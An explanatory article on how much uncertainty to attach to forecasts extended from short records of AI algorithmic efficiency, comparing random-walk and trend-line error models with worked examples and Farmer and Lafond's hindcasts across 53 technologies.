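# How much to trust short-record trends in algorithmic efficiency for AI forecasts

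## What a short efficiency record is and what a forecast asks of it

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation it takes to reach a fixed level of performance on the same hardware. In artificial intelligence it has risen quickly for more than a decade, and forecasters often extend the measured rate a few years ahead. A typical forecaster has a record of three to eleven years, over which the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) needed to train a model to a given score fell, on average, to about a third of the previous year's level. Extending that rate three years gives a forecast of about one twenty-seventh of today's compute. The possible error in that forecast is harder to estimate. It depends on how long the record is, how unevenly the gains arrived from year to year, and how far ahead the forecaster looks.

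### What researchers measure

Software for planning and scheduling gives a clean case of algorithmic efficiency. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, describe a benchmark of 1,892 optimization problems, drawn from industry and universities, on which Robert Bixby compared 21 years of commercial software releases. With the hardware held fixed, the software got twice as fast every 13 months. (Bixby ran a company that sold one of the programs, so he had a reason to show large gains.)

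Training efficiency is algorithmic efficiency measured by the compute needed to train a model to a fixed score. Hernandez and Brown used the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier whose top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test images. By 2019, EfficientNet could reach that accuracy with 44 times less compute, because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and each pass took half the arithmetic. Hernandez and Brown counted arithmetic operations, so faster chips did not affect the result, but better data does. The *AI software progress* page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists data quality and training techniques alongside algorithms as sources of the gain, so "algorithmic" efficiency includes gains from more than algorithms alone.

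Inference means running a trained model, and the inference price at fixed performance is the lowest price of running any available model that reaches a fixed score. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that in January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in doctoral-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

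Prices also change for reasons unrelated to algorithms, because chips get cheaper and sellers undercut each other. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to remove both effects by looking only at open models, to control for competition, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining efficiency gain was around a factor of 3 per year.

A record is short when it covers few years, however many models it includes. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 231 models, but they date from 2012 to 2023, so the record length (m), the number of yearly changes available for estimating the rate, is at most 11. Another thousand models from the same years would make the estimate of the average gain more precise, but the forecaster would still have at most 11 yearly changes from which to judge how much the rate of progress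 varies over time.

The choice of years matters too. Ho and colleagues' record implies a gain of about 3 times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses models from 2023 to 2025 and estimates 16 to 60 times a year. Part of the gap arises because the MIRI figure includes improvements that developers make after the main training run, which Ho and colleagues left out. It is hard to tell how much of the rest is real acceleration and how much is noise from a two-year window.

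### Rates, halving times and logarithms

Researchers publish these rates in several units. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, lists three: Ho and colleagues' estimate that compute needs halve every 8 months; a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that efficiency improves by a factor of about 4 a year; and Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of a factor of 3 a year. As halving times, these are 8, 6 and 7½ months, so they agree more closely than they appear to in their published units.

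The common scale is the natural logarithm. If compute needs fall steadily at a rate g, then after t years

compute(t) = compute(0) × e^(−g × t)

and the logarithm of compute falls by g every year. This g is the improvement rate, and two conversions follow from it:

gain per year = e^g

halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / g, or about 8.3 / g

A halving every 8 months therefore means g = 1.04, and e^1.04 is a gain of 2.8 times a year.

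| Source | Published as | Gain per year | Halving time | g |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | halving every 16 months | 1.7× | 16 months | 0.52 |
| Ho and colleagues, language models | halving every 8 months | 2.8× | 8 months | 1.04 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, efficiency inferred from prices | 3× a year | 3× | 7.6 months | 1.10 |
| Amodei's guess | 4× a year | 4× | 6 months | 1.39 |
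| Roodman and Bye, inference price | 13× a year | 13× | 3.2 months | 2.56 |

Efficiency gains multiply from year to year, but their logarithms add. Suppose efficiency improves 2-fold in one year, 4-fold in the next and 2.8-fold in the third, or about 23-fold in all. The logarithms of these gains are 0.69, 1.39 and 1.04. Their average is 1.04, the same rate of improvement as halving the compute needed every 8 months. Their standard deviation, 0.35, is the yearly volatility (K), which measures how far a single year's logarithm typically falls from the average.

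On the logarithmic scale, a forecast that is twice too high and one that is twice too low are also equally wrong, by 0.69 either way. The scale prevents the common mistake of multiplying a quarterly percentage fall by four to get a yearly one. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell about 47% a quarter, which would give an impossible yearly fall of 188%. The correct calculation leaves 53% of the price after one quarter and about 8% after four, which is the one-thirteenth in the table.

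### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

Ho and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months for their halving time. A confidence interval is a range for a quantity that nobody can observe directly, here the average rate at which efficiency improved between 2012 and 2023. A prediction interval is a range for a value that someone will eventually observe, such as the compute a developer will need in 2029 to match a model from 2026.

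Carrying the confidence interval forward understates the uncertainty in a forecast. Over three years, a halving time of 14 months gives a 6-fold gain and one of 5 months gives nearly 150-fold, but even this wide range allows only for error in estimating the past average. Using this range as a forecast also assumes that the old average still applies and that each of the next three years will match it exactly. In their summary of the paper for Epoch AI, the researchers wrote that whether similar rates will continue "remains unclear".

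Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, wrote the whole error down for technologies whose costs fall exponentially. Let ĝ be the estimated improvement rate, g the true one and τ the horizon, the number of years ahead. Then

error in the logarithm of cost = τ × (ĝ − g) + (shock in year 1 + … + shock in year τ)

where a shock is the amount by which one year's change departs from the average. Say a forecaster estimates 1.04 when the true rate is 0.94, and looks three years ahead. The misjudged rate adds 0.3 to the error. If the three years also turn out slower than average by 0.4 in total, the error is 0.7, and developers need twice as much compute as the forecaster expected (e^0.7 is 2.0).

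A confidence interval for the rate covers only the τ × (ĝ − g) part, which standard forecasting software tends to leave out. According to *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016), a post on a statistics blog, the usual time-series intervals allow only for random individual errors, so they treat the estimated rate as exact. This matters little with fifty years of data, when ĝ will be close to g, but it matters a lot with five.

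### Calibration and hindcasting

A forecaster's 90% intervals are calibrated if they contain the outcome 90% of the time. Many forecasters' intervals contain it less often than claimed. *Forecast Combination* (2016), a post on the same blog, mentions a study in which 95% intervals contained the outcome only 71% to 87% of the time. Intervals can also be so wide that they almost never miss, which gives the user less guidance than the data could support.

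Judging a forecasting method's calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes. For example, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, forecast the world's solar output in 2050 with a median of about 85 petawatt-hours and a 90% prediction interval of 18 to 290. If the actual figure is 300, their method could still be sound, since one outcome in ten should fall outside a 90% interval.

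Forecasters measure their errors by hindcasting. They pick a date in the past, make a forecast using only the data that existed then, and score it against what happened. For example, Farmer and Lafond's price series for solar modules has 34 yearly values and ends in 2013. To hindcast from 1990, a forecaster estimates the improvement rate from the five changes between 1985 and 1990, forecasts every later year up to 2013, and records how far off each forecast was and whether the price fell inside the forecast interval. The forecaster then repeats the process from 1991.

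Forecast error has to be measured on later data that was left out of the fit. A line fitted to the whole record passes close to the points because it was chosen to do so, and Farmer and Lafond cite several studies in which intervals based on in-sample errors were too narrow.

Farmer and Lafond repeated the exercise on dozens of technologies and pooled the errors, so that the errors from all of them could inform the interval for any one. This let them estimate a roughly 5% chance that solar modules in 2030 would cost at least as much as in 2013. Pooling matters even more for AI, because a record of eleven yearly changes allows only a handful of overlapping hindcasts and a record of three allows practically none. The evidence about calibration therefore has to come mostly from other technologies.

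### Why AI forecasts depend on this number

AI forecasters use efficiency as a multiplier. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines "effective compute" as the efficiency gain times the compute that a developer actually spends on training. In an early calculation of this kind, Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold increase in the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold efficiency gain, and got a 7.5 million-fold increase in effective compute. Ho and colleagues multiplied a 22,000-fold efficiency gain since 2014 by a roughly million-fold rise in physical compute, but cautioned that they had not directly observed an efficiency gain that large in their data. Because the factors multiply, an efficiency forecast that is five times too high makes effective compute five times too high, even if the forecaster knows the number of chips exactly.

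An error in the annual rate also compounds over the length of the forecast. In the February 2026 Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho guesses that the compute needed to train a model to a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold. If the rate held for three years, the total gain would be 8-fold at the low end, 1,000-fold at the central guess and 125,000-fold at the high end. Estimates of when developers could build human-level AI, and of how soon smaller developers could match the leaders, use a figure like this as an input.

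To replace the single figure with a range, the forecaster first needs a model of the errors, and in particular of whether a shortfall in one year persists. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) brings together a decade of work on such models at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. The forecaster then checks how accurate the chosen model's intervals were for other technologies, and whether other methods did better, before looking at the AI data, so that the data can't bias the choice. Next, the forecaster examines the AI records for training and inference and calculates the interval at the horizon in question. AI may differ from solar modules and transistors in ways that break the model's assumptions, so the forecaster has to test for that before putting the range into a larger forecast.

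## Choosing a model of the errors, a trend line or a random walk

Forecasters who extend an AI trend usually fit a straight line and continue it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, puts AI models on a common scale of capability, estimates a gain of 0.55 units a year, and adds 1.65 units to get a score for October 2028. The same method applied in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated later progress. A straight line is often a good central forecast, but its error bars depend on what happens after a bad year. Under a trend line with independent errors, progress is expected to return to the old line, while under a random walk with drift it is expected to continue at the usual pace from the lower point.

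### The two models

Let y(t) be the natural logarithm of cost (or of the compute needed) in year t, and let g be the improvement rate. The trend line with independent errors is

y(t) = y(0) − g × t + e(t)

where e(t) is the amount by which year t misses the line. Independence means that this year's miss gives no information about next year's. If e(4) is 0.3, cost in year 4 is 35% above the line (e^0.3 is 1.35), but the miss in year 5 is as likely to be below the line as above it. The shock has gone.

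The random walk with drift describes each year by reference to the year before:

y(t) = y(t−1) − g + n(t)

where n(t) is that year's shock. Substituting one year into the next shows what happens to the shocks:

y(1) = y(0) − g + n(1)

y(2) = y(1) − g + n(2) = y(0) − 2g + n(1) + n(2)

y(t) = y(0) − g × t + [n(1) + n(2) + … + n(t)]

The random walk replaces the single error in the trend-line equation with a sum of shocks. A shock of 0.3 in year 4 stays in the sum, so cost is 35% higher in every later year than it would have been without the shock.

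The choice of model matters even to a forecaster who knows g exactly. Suppose the misses around the trend line and the yearly shocks in the random walk both have a standard deviation of 0.36. Ten years ahead, the typical error is still 0.36 with the trend line, a factor of 1.4, but 0.36 × √10 = 1.14 with the random walk, a factor of 3.1.

### How the random-walk error grows

The error in a random-walk forecast comes from future shocks and from misestimating the rate. Farmer and Lafond worked out how much each contributes for a record of m yearly changes and a horizon of τ years.

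Each future shock has variance K², where K is the yearly volatility. The shocks are independent, so their variances add, and the sum of τ shocks has variance τ × K².

The estimated rate is the average of m independent past changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecast multiplies the error in this rate by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ² and so adds K² × τ²/m to the variance of the forecast error.

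The past shocks that distorted the estimate are independent of the shocks to come, so the two variances add:

variance of the forecast error = K² × A, where A = τ + τ²/m

The two parts of A are equal when the horizon is as long as the record. With a five-year record, A is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead, and the error in the rate accounts for 0.2 of that. For a forecast ten years ahead, A is 30, and the error in the rate accounts for 20.

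A trend line has an estimated slope too, so its error also grows with the horizon. Sampson (1991), in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*, showed that the forecast variance of both models grows with the square of the horizon once the forecaster has to estimate the parameters. The growth starts from very different levels, though. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, give the approximate variance for a trend line fitted to T points, where σ is the standard deviation of the misses:

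σ² × (1 + 4/T + 12τ/T² + 12τ²/T³)

With ten points the coefficient on τ² is 0.012. The corresponding coefficient for a random walk with ten yearly changes is 0.1.

The formula for A uses the true K, which no forecaster has. The estimate of K comes from the same m changes as the rate, measured around their own average, and a short record can make it much too small by luck. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by replacing the normal distribution with Student's t distribution with m−1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. A 90% prediction interval is then

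forecast ± t × K × √A

where t is the 95th percentile of that distribution. For five changes t is 2.13, against 1.64 for the normal distribution.

The average squared forecast error, in units of the estimated K², is A × (m−1)/(m−3). The factor (m−1)/(m−3) is 1.25 for an eleven-year record, 2 for a five-year record and 3 for a four-year record. It is infinite at three years, which is why Farmer and Lafond never tested the method on records shorter than four years. The interval still exists at three years but is very wide.

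One more change allows a shock to carry over into the following year. In this version the yearly change is

y(t) − y(t−1) = −g + v(t) + θ × v(t−1)

where v(t) is a fresh shock and θ is the autocorrelation. If θ is 0.63, the value that best matched Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors, a shock of 0.10 this year brings another 0.063 next year, and the whole 0.163 is permanent. The rate estimate and the central forecast stay the same. In the interval, A gives way to A*/(1 + θ²), where

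A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)

When θ is zero, A* equals A. For long records and long horizons, the variance with autocorrelation approaches (1+θ)²/(1+θ²) times the variance without it, or 1.9 times when θ is 0.63. When θ is −1, each year cancels the previous year's shock, so the model becomes a trend line. A* is then 2 + 2τ/m + 2τ²/m², which Clements and Hendry derived separately for random-walk forecasts of trend-line data.

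### A worked example

In an invented record, the logarithm of cost fell by 0.9, 1.5, 0.6, 1.3 and 0.9 in five successive years, a total of 5.2 and an average of 1.04 a year. A forecaster wants a 90% interval for the cost three years after the record ends.

For the random walk, the five changes differ from their average by −0.14, 0.46, −0.44, 0.26 and −0.14. The squares of these add to 0.512. Dividing by m−1 = 4 gives 0.128, and the square root is K = 0.358. The rest follows from the formulas:

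A = 3 + 9/5 = 4.8, and √4.8 = 2.19

half-width = 2.13 × 0.358 × 2.19 = 1.67

e^1.67 = 5.3

The cost could therefore be about 5 times higher or lower than the forecast.

With θ = 0.63, the autocorrelated version gives

A* = −1.26 + (1 + 1.008 + 0.397) × 4.8 = 10.28

A*/(1 + θ²) = 10.28/1.397 = 7.36, and √7.36 = 2.71

half-width = 2.13 × 0.358 × 2.71 = 2.07

e^2.07 = 7.9

The trend line takes a little more work. The six values of y, starting from zero, are 0, −0.9, −2.4, −3.0, −4.3 and −5.2. The least-squares line through them falls by 1.05 a year, and the squared misses add to 0.147. Fitting a line uses up two of the six points, which leaves four degrees of freedom and a standard deviation of √(0.147/4) = 0.192. The usual regression formula then widens the interval for a year outside the data. The record runs from year 0 to year 5, its midpoint is 2.5 and the forecast is for year 8:

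1 + 1/6 + (8 − 2.5)²/17.5 = 2.90, and √2.90 = 1.70

half-width = 2.13 × 0.192 × 1.70 = 0.70

e^0.70 = 2.0

(The 17.5 is the sum of the squared distances of the six years from their midpoint.)

| Model | Half-width in logarithms | Factor either way | Three-year gain, 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trend line with independent errors | 0.70 | 2.0 | 12× to 50× |
| Random walk with drift | 1.67 | 5.3 | 4× to 120× |
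| Random walk, θ = 0.63 | 2.07 | 7.9 | 3× to 180× |

The central forecasts are similar, a 25-fold gain for the trend line and a 23-fold gain for the random walks, so the choice of model mainly changes the width of the forecast interval. Extending the random walk's confidence interval for the rate, without adding future shocks, would give a half-width of 3 × 2.13 × 0.358/√5 = 1.02 in natural log units, a factor of 2.8 in either direction.

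The 7.9 is approximate. Farmer and Lafond derived the autocorrelated formula as if the estimated K were independent of the forecast error, and they report that the result is excellent for records of more than 30 years but not very good for five. The true interval is probably wider still, because when neighbouring changes resemble each other, a few of them scatter less than a long series would. With θ = 0.63 and five changes, the estimate of K² is about 18% too low on average.

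### Why more models do not lengthen a record

In a random walk, the average yearly change depends on only two numbers. Adding up the changes cancels every value in between:

ĝ = [y(first year) − y(last year)]/m

In the invented series this is (0 − (−5.2))/5 = 1.04, and the four middle values could be anything.

More frequent data does not make the estimated rate more precise either. Suppose the forecaster splits the five years into 20 quarters. If the shocks are independent, quarterly volatility is K/2, so the average quarterly change has a standard error of (K/2)/√20. Converting to a yearly rate multiplies this by four, which gives 2K/√20 = K/√5, the same standard error as from the five yearly changes.

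Fitting a regression to hundreds of individual models gives a much smaller standard error because the formula treats each model's distance from the line as independent evidence. These distances are often correlated. If a better training method spreads through the field in one year, every later model benefits, so 200 models can all reflect the same lucky year. The extra models do improve the estimate of efficiency in each year, because quirks of individual training runs average out, but they don't add yearly changes from which to estimate the trend.

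The table holds the volatility at 0.358 and the horizon at three years, and changes only the number of yearly changes in the record.

| Record length (m) | A | t | Factor either way at 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 7.5 | 6.31 | nearly 500 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 2.92 | 13 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 2.13 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 1.83 | 3.7 |
| 30 | 3.3 | 1.70 | 3.0 |
| no limit | 3.0 | 1.64 | 2.8 |

Two yearly changes are practically useless on their own. Much of the width at m = 2 and m = 3 comes from not knowing K, which more frequent data can help estimate. Twelve quarterly changes from a three-year record give 11 degrees of freedom instead of 2, which would cut the factor from 13 to about 5. That gain requires the quarterly shocks to be independent, and measurement noise is a bigger share of a quarterly change than of a yearly one. No matter how frequent the data are, the factor for a three-year record can't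 fall below 4.2 at this volatility, because the error in the rate remains.

### The case for the trend line

Some of the scatter in an efficiency record is measurement error. Researchers may have found a badly tuned training run one year and a well-tuned one the next, or a benchmark score may have moved a few points because people ran the benchmark differently. These errors do not accumulate. If researchers overstate efficiency in 2024, the measured gain is too large that year and too small in 2025, but the true level in 2025 is unaffected. A forecaster who puts this scatter into the random-walk formula treats it as permanent shocks and reports an interval that is too wide.

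Clements and Hendry simulated this mistake and its opposite, using series of 100 periods with growth of 2.5% per period and a standard deviation of 5%. When trend lines had generated the data, an analyst using the random-walk model would report a standard error of 0.71 percentage points for the growth rate, but the estimates varied by only 0.07. When random walks had generated the data, an analyst fitting trend lines would report 0.04 points, but the estimates varied by 0.51. In both cases the reported error is wrong by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of periods.

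The mistakes are smaller for a record as short as the invented one, but they are in the same directions. The next table uses the same reasoning to give root-mean-square errors for six yearly values and a three-year horizon. The units are one year's shock where the data follow a random walk and one year's deviation from the line where they follow a trend line.

| Process behind the data | Model the forecaster uses | Actual error | Error the forecaster reports |
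| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random walk | Trend line | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Random walk | Random walk | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Trend line | Trend line | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Trend line | Random walk | 2.0 | 3.4 |

Picking the wrong model barely affects the accuracy of the central forecast and mostly affects the size of the error bar. Wrongly using a trend line gives an error bar about half the right size, while wrongly using a random walk gives one about 1.7 times the right size. Someone who needs to plan for bad cases will usually prefer an error bar that is too large.

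The main reply to the measurement-noise argument is that the autocorrelation usually has the wrong sign. Noise around a trend line makes large and small gains alternate, so in a long series the correlation between neighbouring changes is −0.5. Farmer and Lafond estimated θ, which has the same sign as this correlation, for each of their 53 improving technologies. They set aside eight estimates that were exactly 1 or −1, which they took as signs of a failed fit, and 35 of the other 45 were positive. Five of the eight were at −1, the trend-line value, so excluding them somewhat favours the random walk. Even with all eight included, 38 of 53 are positive.

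Part of that positive autocorrelation may come from the way statisticians compile prices. Many of the series are yearly averages, and Farmer and Lafond note that averaging a random walk over time can itself create substantial autocorrelation. Autocorrelation from this source isn't evidence for a trend line, because the underlying series is still a random walk. Researchers assemble AI efficiency records from scattered papers and benchmark runs, so these records may well contain more measurement noise than a price series such as the yearly average for polyethylene.

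Clements and Hendry found another reason to prefer the random walk in short records. They generated data from a trend line in which 90% of each miss carried into the next period. In samples of fewer than 50 periods, the random walk forecast better than the correct model. The correct model had three parameters to estimate and the random walk had one, and the extra estimation error outweighed the advantage of using the correct model. When they instead generated data from a random walk in which 90% of each shock reversed in the next period, the trend line forecast better in samples of fewer than 100 periods.

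### Why a short record cannot settle the choice

Testing which model fits the AI data is difficult, as the invented series shows. Its falls alternate between small and large, and the correlation between neighbouring changes is about −0.8. That looks like noise around a trend line, and a forecaster who insisted that a random walk must have independent shocks could reject the random walk on these six points.

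Swapping the third and fourth years, so that the falls are 0.9, 1.5, 1.3, 0.6 and 0.9, brings the correlation to zero and removes the evidence for a trend line. The trend-line interval widens from a factor of 2.0 to 2.8, while the random-walk interval doesn't change, because its formula doesn't use the order of the changes. A conclusion that depends on the order of two years is too weak to base a forecast on. Even the original order doesn't rule out accumulating shocks, since a random walk with measurement noise would zigzag in the same way.

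Economists address this question with unit-root tests, which start by assuming that shocks are permanent. Blough (1992), in *The Relationship between Power and Level for Generic Unit Root Tests*, proved that if a test is valid for every kind of random walk and wrongly rejects a true one 5% of the time, it has at most a 5% chance of correctly rejecting when shocks do fade. For any random walk, there is some process whose shocks fade so slowly that no test can tell the two apart from a finite record. Tests do better when the analyst rules out some kinds of random walk in advance, but the result then depends on which kinds the analyst excluded.

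More data points within the same years also add little to a test for a random walk. Perron and Shiller, in *Testing the Random Walk Hypothesis*, calculated the power of such tests when a fixed span of time is sampled at different frequencies. In a wide range of cases, power depended more on the number of years than on the number of observations.

Even a long record may not be enough to choose between the two models. Clements and Hendry applied both to 124 yearly values of British national income, from 1870 to 1993. The trend line's intervals were generally too narrow and the random walk's too wide. The random walk gave better forecasts 25 and 50 years ahead, and the trend line did better at 75 and 100.

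Fast growth makes it harder to tell a random walk with drift from a linear trend, which is a problem for AI records. *Dynamical Parameters* (2026) tried to identify the process behind a series from the internal states of neural networks trained to forecast. When the process was a random walk with drift, the most common wrong answer for seven of the networks was a linear trend. In the four networks it examined more closely, it recognised fewer of the random walks as the drift grew, because over a limited window a steep random walk looks like a slightly noisy line. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a forum analysis of measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete, describes a similar problem in identifying the shape of the trend itself.

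Some economists think that testing is worthwhile anyway. Diebold and Kilian's *Unit Root Tests Are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models* (1999) used simulations to compare three strategies: always using the random-walk form, never using it, and choosing with a unit-root test. Choosing with the test gave better forecasts than always using the random-walk form. Clements and Hendry accept this result but add that it may not hold when the trend breaks. They also regard the random-walk form as more robust after a break, because its forecasts start from the latest observation rather than from a line fitted to data from before the break. A record with five or ten yearly changes also provides almost no data for the test.

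Farmer and Lafond's cost series were also mostly too short for unit-root tests, often covering only 15 or 20 years, so they compared the models' forecasts across many technologies.

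## How the random walk did on 53 technologies

When Farmer and Lafond forecast past costs from short records, the random walk was more accurate on average than a fitted trend line, especially a few years ahead. Its errors grew with the horizon at the pace the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. To account for the difference, they let part of each shock carry over into the next year, with θ = 0.63. Whether an AI forecaster can rely on the resulting intervals depends on how Farmer and Lafond arrived at that value and which technologies they tested it on.

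### The cost records

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 yearly series of unit costs, or in a few cases prices. Most came from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, whose compilers collected whatever data they could find in the literature. Farmer and Lafond kept the 53 series that showed statistically significant improvement over the whole record.

| Sector | Series kept | Examples | Improvement rate (g) |
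| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemicals and metals | 39 | polyethylene, ammonia, aluminium | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Hardware | 4 | transistors, memory chips, hard drives, laser diodes | 0.36 to 0.58 |
| Energy | 4 | solar modules, Danish wind turbines | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Consumer goods | 3 | cars, black-and-white televisions | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| Food | 2 | US milk, Japanese beer | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Genomics | 1 | DNA sequencing | 0.84 |

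Most of the 53 technologies are industrial chemicals that improved slowly. The median improvement rate is about 0.07 a year, and only DNA sequencing and the four kinds of hardware improved faster than 0.12. None of the 53 reached the rate of 1.04 that Ho and colleagues estimated for training language models.

The series are also short. The median series has 15 yearly values, the shortest (sorbitol, a sweetener) has 8 and the longest (US milk) has 79. Many of the chemical series end together because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972.

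The units are not always comparable over time. A television set from the end of the data series is a much better product than one from the beginning, so the price per set understates the progress. Farmer and Lafond argue that cleaner data would very likely improve the forecasts, but that dropping every questionable series would have left them with almost no data.

### Running the hindcast

Farmer and Lafond hindcast every series as in the solar-module example, basing each forecast on five yearly changes and looking at most 20 years ahead. Sorbitol's eight values allow only three forecasts, and all 53 technologies together gave 6,391.

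Using only five changes makes poor use of a 30-year record, as Farmer and Lafond acknowledge, but a short window leaves more later years for testing forecasts. It also makes the test similar to forecasting from a short AI record.

An error of 0.2 in the logarithm of cost is huge for milk, whose volatility is 0.02, but small for DNA sequencing, whose volatility is 0.83. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by the volatility estimated from the same five changes that produced the forecast. If the random-walk model is right, the divided errors follow the same distribution for every technology after adjusting for the forecast horizon, so they can be pooled.

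The 6,391 forecasts are far from independent. Forecasts of the cost in 2000 made from 1990 and from 1991 share nine of the future yearly shocks and four of the five yearly changes used to estimate the improvement rate. To find out how much the pooled scores could vary by luck, Farmer and Lafond simulated the whole dataset thousands of times. Each simulated technology had the same record length, improvement rate and volatility as the real one, with random shocks and a chosen value of θ. They ran the same forecasting procedure on the simulated costs and checked whether the real errors looked like the simulated ones.

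### How the errors grew

The next table gives the mean squared error of random-walk forecasts based on five yearly changes, in units of the estimated K². The first two error columns come from the formulas in the previous section. The last column is double the one before it, because the observed errors were about twice what the model with θ = 0 predicts, so its figures are rough.

| Horizon | Predicted if costs follow a trend line with independent errors | Predicted if costs follow a random walk with θ = 0 | Observed, roughly |
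| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 6 | 20 | 40 |
| 10 years | 14 | 60 | 120 |
| 20 years | 42 | 200 | 400 |

If technologies returned to their old trend lines after a bad year, the errors at ten years would have been about a ninth of their actual size. This is much stronger evidence than any test on a single short series could give. It doesn't prove that each cost follows a random walk, because a trend line whose slope changes from time to time would also produce large errors. Several of the series contain clear changes of trend, which Farmer and Lafond left in the data without modeling, so the observed errors include their effect.

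Before the test, Farmer and Lafond thought the errors might well grow faster than a random walk implies because of long memory, in which shocks stay correlated over very long periods. They did not pursue the idea after the observed errors ran parallel to the random-walk curve out to 20 years.

Occasional very large shocks could not explain the doubling either. Farmer and Lafond simulated random walks with heavy-tailed shocks and found that such shocks add error mostly at short horizons, but the real errors were too large at long horizons as well.

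### Where θ = 0.63 comes from

Farmer and Lafond estimated θ in two ways and got very different answers. In one, they estimated it separately for each technology, left out the eight failed fits, and averaged the rest, weighted by the number of forecasts. This gave 0.25. In the other, they simulated the dataset with many values of θ and found that 0.63 produced forecast errors that matched the real ones on average over horizons of 1 to 20 years.

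With θ = 0, the predicted errors are well outside the range expected from chance. With θ = 0.25, they are somewhat too small at horizons of one to six years and barely acceptable beyond that. With θ = 0.63, they fit at every horizon, though the observed error one year ahead is at the edge of the range.

They also tested the shape of the error distribution. They rescaled all the errors using a given θ, pooled them, and measured how far they were from the Student's t distribution that the model predicts. With θ = 0.25, between 0.1% and 1.1% of simulated datasets were as far from it as the real data, depending on how they measured the distance. With θ = 0.63, 16% to 21% were. They therefore rejected 0.25 and accepted 0.63.

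The one-year forecasts give little support for reading 0.63 to mean that 63% of each year's surprise turns up again the next year. If that much did, adding 0.63 of the latest shock to next year's forecast would cut the squared one-year error by up to 28%. Farmer and Lafond tried this kind of correction with a range of values. One year ahead, the best value was 0.26, close to the direct estimate, and the forecasts improved by only a few percent. The best value rose to 0.40 at two years and 0.66 at ten.

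So the true carry-over from one year to the next is probably nearer 0.25, and the rest of the 0.63 makes up for something the model leaves out, most likely an improvement rate that shifts now and then. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) write in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that they included the same term partly to raise the theoretical errors until they matched the observed ones.

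This may not matter much for setting the width of an interval, because a forecaster wants error bars as wide as past errors justify, whatever caused those errors. It matters more when someone measures a low θ on a new record and concludes that the interval can be narrower. Direct estimates of θ on the 53 technologies were also low, and intervals based on them would have been too narrow.

### Longer records and longer horizons

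Farmer and Lafond repeated the exercise with windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 yearly changes. The errors kept shrinking as the window got longer, roughly as the formula predicts for a constant rate. If improvement rates had changed a lot over time, older data would have been a poor guide, and the errors would have stopped shrinking at some point.

At a ten-year horizon and with θ = 0.63, the formula implies that lengthening the record from 5 changes to 16 cuts the mean squared error, measured in units of estimated volatility, to about a third. Some of that drop comes from a steadier volatility estimate, and the squared forecast errors themselves fall by a little over 40%.

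The window was limited to 16 changes because fewer than a third of the technologies have records long enough for a wider one. Extending it to 35 changes left five technologies and gave similar results.

For AI, this is a reason to use all eleven years of the language-model record rather than rely on the latest two, even though progress looks much faster in those two. How strong a reason it is depends on how closely AI resembles the tested technologies. The sample may also make long windows look better than they are, because technologies that improved steadily were more likely to pass the significance test for inclusion than ones that improved and then stopped.

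The forecasts had no detectable bias at horizons up to 11 years. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. The evidence for this is thin, because with five-change windows only 20 of the 53 series are long enough for a 12-year forecast and only nine for a 20-year one. Of the 121 forecasts at 20 years, 54 are for US milk. A slowdown in two or three long series could produce the whole effect.

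Few AI forecasters look more than eleven years ahead, but calendar time may be the wrong measure. At the median rate in the sample, a cost roughly halves in eleven years. AI training, at 1.04 a year, achieves the same reduction in under nine months. If technologies slow down after a certain amount of improvement rather than a certain number of years, the bias could appear early in an AI forecast. Transistors are a counterexample, since their cost fell at an average rate of 0.50 a year for 37 years.

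### How far the intervals are calibrated

With θ = 0.63, the forecast errors across the whole collection are close to the predicted distribution, so 90% intervals contained the outcome about 90% of the time. Three things limit what a forecaster can conclude from this.

The predicted and actual errors match in average size because Farmer and Lafond chose θ to make them match, using the same forecasts on which they then tested the model. They fairly point out that this could have failed, since one value of θ had to fit 20 horizons at once, and there might have been no value below 1 that made the predicted errors large enough. The shape of the error distribution was a partly separate test. But it would have been cleaner to choose θ using half of the technologies and test the intervals on the other half.

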